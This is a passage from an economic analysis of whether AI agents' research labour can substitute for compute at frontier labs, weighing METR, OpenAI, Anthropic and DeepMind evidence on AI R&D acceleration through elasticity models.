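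Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the developer's version. The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version, whereas the best agent in the original study closed 36% of it across all four models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the March 2026 scores shouldn't be read as a limit on what agents can do.

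### More time, more thinking and more chips

If research labour can replace compute, an agent should be able to make up for having fewer chips by thinking harder. PostTrainBench provides only limited evidence on this, because an extra hour gives an agent both more time to think and more time on the chip, and the results can't show which of the two helped. Agents scored about 10% to 12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten.

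Changing a model's reasoning effort comes closer to changing labour alone. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium, and its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer sessions forced it to compress its memory of earlier work more often. GPT-5.3 Codex used 2.8 times as many tokens at high effort and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%, but it also took nearly twice as long. With only a few runs at each setting, neither result is strong evidence about substitution.

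More tellingly, most agents stopped well before their ten hours were up. GPT-5.3 Codex took an hour and 39 minutes even at high effort. When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth. An agent that leaves most of its chip time unused isn't short of compute. These agents seem to have run out of ideas to try, and nearly all of them used the same basic method, training the model on examples of good answers.

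METR gave agents far more compute in its July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026, gave each 32 H100s and let them spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

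METR estimates from interviews with contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It uses this to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would have achieved as much as the agent. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and above those budgets people would have achieved more for the same money. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

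For the newer models, gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 helped about as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, compute was less than a tenth of the costs of two prolific human contributors, who had 25 records between them. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, or around $300 a record. They worked an average of 24 hours on each of the records that METR asked about, which is worth $3,600 at METR's assumed wage. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

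The agents had many more chips than these contributors and found less. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values for the same few settings, and the contest's maintainer judged that only about half of its speed-up was worth keeping. METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would have made the runs cheaper without raising the best result. On this problem, then, weak research judgement held the agents back.

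All of this is consistent with the view that compute limits frontier research. A speedrun experiment takes two minutes, while METR notes that testing a pre-training method on a frontier model may cost millions of dollars in compute. Ideas are bound to be the scarce input when experiments need almost no compute, so the speedrun can't show which input is scarce at a leading lab.

### Agents at OpenAI

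OpenAI published figures on its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September, and followed it in November with a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". The table shows how often agents completed tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
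|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may not explain the whole increase, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents. Someone who has learned what an agent is good at will see it fail less often. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess whether agents had succeeded, and left out the sessions the classifier couldn't classify.

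Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Both tasks bear on whether labour can replace compute. An agent that notices a failing run early saves the compute the run would have wasted, which is one of the savings Davidson expects from abundant labour. Better inference code lets the same chips do more work. However, these success rates don't show how much compute the agents saved.

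The September report also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This could mean that coding had been holding experiments back. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and the count doesn't measure how large or useful the experiments were. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor", which may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### From eight times the code to faster progress

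AI tools speed up AI progress only if the extra code makes researchers more productive and their extra output improves the models. The evidence is strongest for the increase in code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor to OpenAI's Codex software produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

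Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what the eightfold figure implies for "researcher uplift", by which he means how many times faster all of a researcher's work would have to go to be equally useful. His simplest model is

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at half. He assumes that AI doesn't help with anything else. If AI also made the other half of their work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

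The formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. This is separate from σ, the elasticity between labour and compute. Kwa found that changing the coding elasticity makes surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
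| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When the elasticity is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work. They would then write eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, and the time they saved would raise the rest of their output. When the elasticity is high, they spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when code has grown by a factor near $e^2$, or 7.4, which is close to eight.

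At an elasticity of zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only shift the half of their time they had spent on it to other work, so their output, and the code they needed for it, could at most double. Kwa takes the eightfold increase in code as proof that coding and other work aren't such strict complements. That follows only if the extra code was worth writing, which his critics doubt.

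Some of the code probably wouldn't have been written without AI. In METR's first trial, developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they had it. Kwa also describes colleagues who generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks. People may use AI much more on low-stakes code than on important code, and allowing for this reduces his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it surveyed technical workers, asking separately about increases in their speed and in the value of what they produced.

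Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too much on one metric, and suggests that the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. A 2.5-fold increase gives an uplift of 1.6 in Kwa's simple formula.

Research speed also depends on compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, while Ho and Whitfill's budget figures imply a labour weight of about a third. The next table applies both labour weights with compute held fixed. The middle row uses Kwa's central assumption from the trial, that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function.

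| Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Research speed, labour weight 0.55 | Research speed, labour weight one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |

So eight times as much code could make research 1.8 times as fast or barely speed it up. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's weights raises research input about 1.6-fold. One year's growth in compute may therefore help research as much as all the coding tools have so far.

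Even a real gain in research speed has a delayed effect on measured capabilities, because a lab must first train a model with the new methods. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-off increase in research effort speeds up software progress only temporarily, and the pace then slows again unless effort keeps growing.

### Why a large uplift can leave progress unchanged

If a lab's researchers become far more productive but its models improve no faster, the lab may be short of compute or of research judgement. A modest acceleration is just as ambiguous. One lab might have plenty of chips and researchers who spend half their time coding. If AI cuts that time to zero but can't help with the other half, and the lab needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, research goes only twice as fast. Another lab might have AI that does every part of the job well and multiplies research labour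 tenfold, while its chips stay fixed. With σ = 1 and a two-thirds weight on compute, its research goes about 2.2 times as fast. The first lab needs better judgement and the second needs more chips, but an outsider who saw only how much the coding tools helped and how fast research progressed couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI's data suggest that people still supply most of the judgement. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, measurements of uplift will start to cover something closer to research labour as a whole. So far they have mostly covered implementation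 work, so a disappointing result doesn't show what a lab could do with abundant good judgement.

### What OpenAI pays for AI labour

AI labs' purchases may be a better guide to what they lack than their statements are. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. This fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day, usage over 250 working days would come to $600,000, twice the $300,000 that METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher.

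A company that spends this much on AI labour evidently finds it useful, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest compute bottleneck, where extra labour adds nothing. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so what it really gives up to run the agents is the experiments or customer service those chips could have handled instead. If managers allocate chips sensibly, the last chip given to agents is worth about as much to research as the last one given to experiments. That would be true at any σ, so the level of spending isn't evidence of how well agents can replace experiments.

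The trend in spending might show whether σ is above or below 1. As with the labs' purchases discussed earlier, when one input becomes cheaper, a lab will spend a larger share of its budget on it if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1. Agents have made many kinds of research labour much cheaper. If a person costs $1,200 a day, adding $2,400 a day of agents triples the spending on labour per researcher. Spending on experiments has also grown, but OpenAI hasn't published by how much. If it less than tripled per researcher, labour's share rose, which would suggest high substitution. If it also tripled, labour's share didn't change, which would suggest a σ of 1.

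The recent growth also reflects people learning to use tools that were much less capable a year ago. It can't go on for long, because if the median kept doubling every month, it would reach nearly $10 million a day by October 2027. The share of research chips that goes to agents once spending levels off will be more informative than the rise.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months with the best agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI, but the trade was hypothetical. Taken literally, the answer implies that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, or 1.7 times as much per person. But the question compares two kinds of labour, and if chips were the main constraint, losing colleagues wouldn't slow a team much anyway. Asking how much of their compute they would trade would have been more useful.

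On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Researchers clearly had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if compute were scarce. But the report doesn't compare the value of the new runs with that of the work they replaced, and a team with only mediocre ideas would probably have used the free GPUs too.

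## Anthropic's faster progress in 2025–26 and the dispute over its cause

Most studies of AI tools measure how much faster people work, not whether the resulting models improve faster. Outsiders have studied both at Anthropic, which makes it the closest thing so far to a lab that has had a large, sudden increase in research labour. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, staff estimated that the gain from their best internal model was about twelvefold.

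Anthropic also estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For this estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

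Having Claude grade its own importance is a weakness, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. If labour had been the scarce input, Anthropic's models should have started improving much faster over this period.

### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence on how Anthropic's progress changed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

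METR measures progress using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It compares how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
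| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken roughly two years at the old rate. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because combining scores from many tests into one scale requires an assumption about how the tests' difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models have also nearly saturated many of the benchmarks, so the newest models' scores depend on fewer and fewer hard tasks.

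METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger than it was.

Progress may instead have jumped once and then returned to its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change more likely.

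Anthropic's progress probably sped up, though how much is still very uncertain. The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### METR's explanation, and the evidence it couldn't publish

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. A speed-up from hiring would still fit the idea-bound view, because hiring adds research labour, but AI would then explain less of the speed-up.

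METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure or the absence of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the material it saw but could not describe includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redactions cover what someone would need to tell a shortage of labour from a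 shortage of compute.

The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In a post that Brinsa quotes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's public statements have been a little more cautious than its private ones. In August it said AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.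 *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. It isn't obvious which way those two interests would push its estimates.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the speed at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

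First, researchers contribute only part of the progress. Models improve because researchers find compute multipliers and because training runs get bigger. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

$$g=s\,m+(1-s)$$

Here $g$ is how many times faster models improve overall, $s$ is the share of earlier progress that came from software, and $m$ is how many times faster compute multipliers now accumulate. If $g$ is 2, then $m$ is 2.5 when $s$ is two thirds and 3 when $s$ is one half. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

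The second step brings in research compute:

$$m=u^{\beta}c^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $u$ is the labour uplift, $\beta$ is the weight on labour, and $c$ is research compute relative to its old growth path. Cotra weights labour and compute equally and assumes that research compute stayed on that path, so $c = 1$ and $u = m^2$. For multipliers to arrive two to three times as fast ($m$ of 2 to 3), the labour uplift would then have to be four to nine times.

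Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff numbers can't grow much faster than before to make up for this, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift reaches roughly tenfold after several months.

That allowance may even be too low. Suppose software efficiency tripled each year before the acceleration, and research effort had to triple each year to achieve this. To double efficiency's growth rate, effort must double at once. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and effort must be 3.5 times what it would have been on its old path. If labour and compute have equal weights and research compute gets no extra increase, the labour uplift must rise from fourfold to twelvefold after six months and 36-fold after a year.

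Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. It is as though everyone at Anthropic had ten days to work for each day that passed outside. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if gains this large compound.

### The calculation assumes σ = 1

Cotra's formula is Cobb-Douglas, which assumes that σ is 1, so the tenfold figure is not evidence about σ. A different value of σ, or a different weight, would imply a different uplift from the same acceleration.

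Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out the similar model behind Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour a weight of 0.55. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. A fourfold labour uplift then makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3 times. Greenblatt isn't sure of the weights and considers either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. He trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold.

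The next table gives the labour uplift that would double overall progress, assuming software supplied two thirds of past progress and research compute stayed on its old path. The table leaves out the third step, the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| σ | Weight on labour | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.5 | 4.5x |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.7x |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5.3x |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.3x |
| 1 | 0.3 | 21x |
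| 0.83 | 0.5 | 7.7x |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 11x |

The implied uplift depends more on labour's weight than on σ here. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the uplift almost sixfold, while lowering σ from 2.58 to 0.71 raises it about two and a half times. The size of the acceleration matters at least as much as the weight. With equal weights and σ = 1, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration corresponds to anything from a twofold to a sixteenfold uplift.

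Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treats the figure as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its small sample, framing and coarse answers, and cited its own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

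Estimates of the gain also depend on how the question is worded. Greenblatt means something close to Kwa's researcher uplift, which is much lower than the figure people would give if asked how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55-fold.

If the twelvefold figure is too high by the same proportion, the real uplift is about 4.7-fold. Greenblatt's formula then gives overall progress 1.9 times as fast, exactly what METR measured. Taken at face value, the twelvefold figure gives progress 2.9 times as fast, which METR wouldn't find surprising either. Neither calculation accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Since numbers this far apart both fit, agreement with Cotra's figure or METR's is weak evidence.

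Anthropic seems to have used a more pessimistic model. According to Redwood Research, the company estimated in its technical report on Mythos Preview that AI would double overall progress only if the uplift reached about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it then observed. In a Cobb-Douglas model where software accounts for two thirds of progress, that implies a weight on labour of about a quarter. Greenblatt was very sceptical of the estimate and asked the company to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

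### Tadepalli's objection

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its earlier trend, and METR's statement about compute concerns training. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli asks what happened to the compute used for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, each experiment became more valuable, and the company had a strong reason to give them more chips.

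He works this out with Greenblatt's exponents. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by $k$. The benefit from one more unit of research compute is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{k}{c}\right)^{0.55}$$

Before the change, $k$ and $c$ were both 1. If the unit price of compute hasn't changed, a sensible lab keeps buying compute until this expression returns to 1, which happens when $c=k$. Research compute should therefore rise by the same factor as labour, and progress rises by a factor of $k^{0.55}\times k^{0.45}=k$. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

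Applying this to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI and shifts 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other causes, such as hiring.

Both sets of figures could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, then neither contribution would have happened without AI, and the whole 80% should be attributed to AI. Tadepalli suggests this may be what METR meant. But a government that wants to know whether limits on chips would slow AI progress needs to know what AI would have achieved if research compute had not risen. If labour and research compute both doubled, research went twice as fast, but if only labour had doubled, it would have gone only 1.46 times as fast.

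The same objection weakens Cotra's inference. If research compute rose in proportion to labour, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough to make multipliers arrive 2.5 times as fast, whereas Cotra's method gives 6.3. This holds for every σ in the table, and even for σ = 0, because doubling both inputs always doubles the production function's output. An acceleration in which labour and compute grew together therefore can't be used to estimate how well one replaces the other.

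### How much did research compute rise?

Tadepalli's 44% depends on Anthropic having raised research compute by the full amount, and he admits that the cost of extra compute probably isn't constant. A lab has to buy more chips, which may be scarce, or take them from training and paying customers. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the lab stops adding compute sooner, and AI accounts for a larger share of the faster progress. He calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

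Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate compute. Tadepalli finds that AI's share could reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He would be shocked by that, because he thinks frontier labs agonise over compute allocation every month.

The 80% and 75% figures seem to be shares of the combined contribution of AI and research compute. The next table instead gives AI's share of the whole acceleration and, as METR does, attributes a fifth of it to other causes. "Half" means half the full response in logarithms, so a fourfold rise in labour leads to a doubling of research compute.

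| Weight on labour | No rise in research compute | Half the full response | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 66% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 80% | 57% | 44% |
| One third | 80% | 40% | 27% |

The bottom row uses the weight that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's budget. Tadepalli notes that AI companies seem to spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight on labour below 0.55. It would take a weight of about 0.9 to bring the estimate back near METR's figure, which he considers implausible.

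His argument has a more serious problem than the ones he lists. If research compute kept growing at its old rate, it can't explain why progress sped up, because that growth was already supporting the old rate of progress. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. On those figures, spending had been growing about fourfold a year for about three years.

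For research compute to end up 2.5 times above its old path, then, Anthropic would have had to buy compute even faster than before or give research a much larger share of it. A lab that already gave half its compute to research could at most double that share, and only by cutting off its customers. Anthropic had a strong reason to keep its customers, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But that revenue also pays for more chips, and an average over three years could hide faster buying in 2026. It seems more likely that research compute rose part of the way to that level than all the way, but nobody outside the company can tell.

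Tadepalli also has a good explanation for why METR saw no bottleneck ahead. He thinks Anthropic won't run short of compute for experiments over the next year because it can buy more. A company that quadruples its compute spending every year can truthfully report no shortage, even if its research would slow sharply on a fixed stock of chips. The case of a fixed stock is the one that matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

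### What Anthropic has published about its compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic described compute as one of the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it important in any agreement to slow AI development.

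Anthropic published figures for one week, 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

The 12% is lower than the 26% of research work that Claude led in August, perhaps because AI was leading the tasks that need little compute while people kept control of the experiments that need a lot. That would fit METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". But the two figures come from different months, the automation index was rising quickly, and a count of tasks isn't comparable with a share of chips.

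Neither figure can settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli. Both are shares of research and development compute, so they would be the same if the total had doubled or halved. They also cover a single week, nine months after the acceleration began, with no figures from before October 2025 for comparison. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway. Even a completed check would have shown only how compute was divided at one time, not the growth in experiments.

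Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log the GPU hours of every workload and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. This would provide much better evidence. Total GPU hours would show whether a lab was buying compute faster than before. But their category of capabilities research combines experiments, data generation, training stronger models and running internal agents. Testing Tadepalli's explanation would require separating at least the experiments from the final training runs and from the agents, which count as labour. The underlying logs would allow this because they would record each job's code and which agent had started it.

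### What each side can claim

People who think ideas are the constraint can fairly say that Anthropic received a great deal of extra labour from AI and that its models then improved faster than Greenblatt, for one, had expected. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. If limits on experiments had made more labour useless, AI could have contributed nothing, but METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, believed that it had contributed most. Their view deserves some weight even without the details.

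This is weak evidence, though, because a moderate compute bottleneck predicts nearly the same thing. At σ = 0.71, with research compute growing as it did before, an elevenfold increase in labour is enough to double the pace of progress, and Anthropic's staff say they have a twelvefold increase. Even in the company's pessimistic model, where doubling the pace takes a fortyfold increase, a twelvefold one still makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR's attribution implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and Tadepalli's implies about 1.4 times.

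Those who think compute limits progress can point out that nobody has yet seen AI labour speed up a frontier lab on a fixed stock of chips. But Anthropic's experience isn't evidence of a compute bottleneck, because Tadepalli inferred the rise in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and his inference assumes that AI had already made the researchers more productive.

Yearly figures for Anthropic's experimental compute since 2024 would narrow the dispute considerably. If research compute had stayed on its old path, the strictest bottleneck would be ruled out for this lab. Ruling out σ = 0.71 would also require a larger acceleration. At that value, with equal weights and no extra growth in compute, compute multipliers could arrive at most 5.7 times as fast as before. Anthropic's overall progress would therefore have to exceed about four times its old rate, twice METR's current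 estimate, to rule that value out.

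## Google DeepMind's steady trend and the public record of discoveries

Google DeepMind has reported no speed-up like Anthropic's. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

According to secondhand accounts of the report, AI writes over 75% of DeepMind's production code, agents' share of code changes rose from 7.5% to 11.9% between April and September 2026, and the company's index of model capability has risen by about 0.1 points a month for two years.

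Steady progress while AI does a lot of the work may be only weak evidence for the compute-bound view, because the figures could describe a small increase in labour. The 75% could cover anything from autocompleted lines to whole programs, so it is hard to convert into extra research. The agents' share is easier to interpret. If people make as many code changes as they would have made without agents, agents raised the total by 8.1% in April and 13.5% in September, which means they increased DeepMind's output of code changes by about 5% over those five months. Neither view predicts that a 5% increase in one kind of research labour would visibly change a capability trend.

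Argon did very well on outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it a score of 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google had released nothing above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had already made about half of that 23-point gain. A larger training run, which raises scores even if research is going no faster, may explain much of the rest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's parent Alphabet said in July it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4.

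In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab has given AI agents some of its compute, which they use to test ideas for Gemini's successor. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents get.

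Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't necessarily contradict the October finding. A lab can release models more often without progressing faster if each release is a smaller improvement. AI could also be a major factor in keeping progress at its earlier rate, if that rate has become harder to sustain. And research may have sped up since DeepMind collected its data.

### Why either view could produce a straight line

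DeepMind's inputs have presumably grown along with everyone else's. If research compute and research labour both grow at a steady rate, software should improve at a steady rate whichever is scarcer.

Progress can also stay steady while the labour behind it rises, because ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a fairly constant percentage each year while the number of researchers working on them rose enormously. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) gives the economist Michael Webb's argument that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller allows 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred or a million before. So if more researchers produce the same percentage growth, each must be contributing less. *Science is getting harder* describes similar trends in crop yields and healthcare. An AI lab in this position would need more and more help from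 its models just to keep its progress steady.

The help from AI tools may also be too recent to show in the trend. Suppose a lab's research effort normally triples every year, and AI tools add 20%. Effort normally takes about two months to grow by that much, so the tools put the lab roughly two months ahead of its old trend. Progress then continues at the old rate. Two months of progress on DeepMind's index is 0.2 points. By comparison, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini on Epoch AI's index is about five points wide, which is more than four months of progress at that index's recent rate of 14 points a year.

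Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, so DeepMind must be using a different scale. We therefore can't use the 0.1 to measure how fast DeepMind is progressing, only to check whether its pace has changed. Even that is uncertain if the figure has been rounded, since a slope could more than double, from 0.06 to 0.14, and still round to 0.1.

Another problem is that a capability index has no natural unit. Indices like Epoch AI's infer both how able the models are and how hard the tests are from the same scores. If the index underestimates how much harder the newest tests are than the old ones, a line that looks straight should curve upwards. This is largely why METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much.

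The trend's starting date also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. A two-year trend line ending in autumn 2026 starts after that acceleration, so it can be straight and still much steeper than the earlier trend. The acceleration does little to show whether compute or ideas limit progress, because reasoning was a new idea that also gave labs a new way to use compute.

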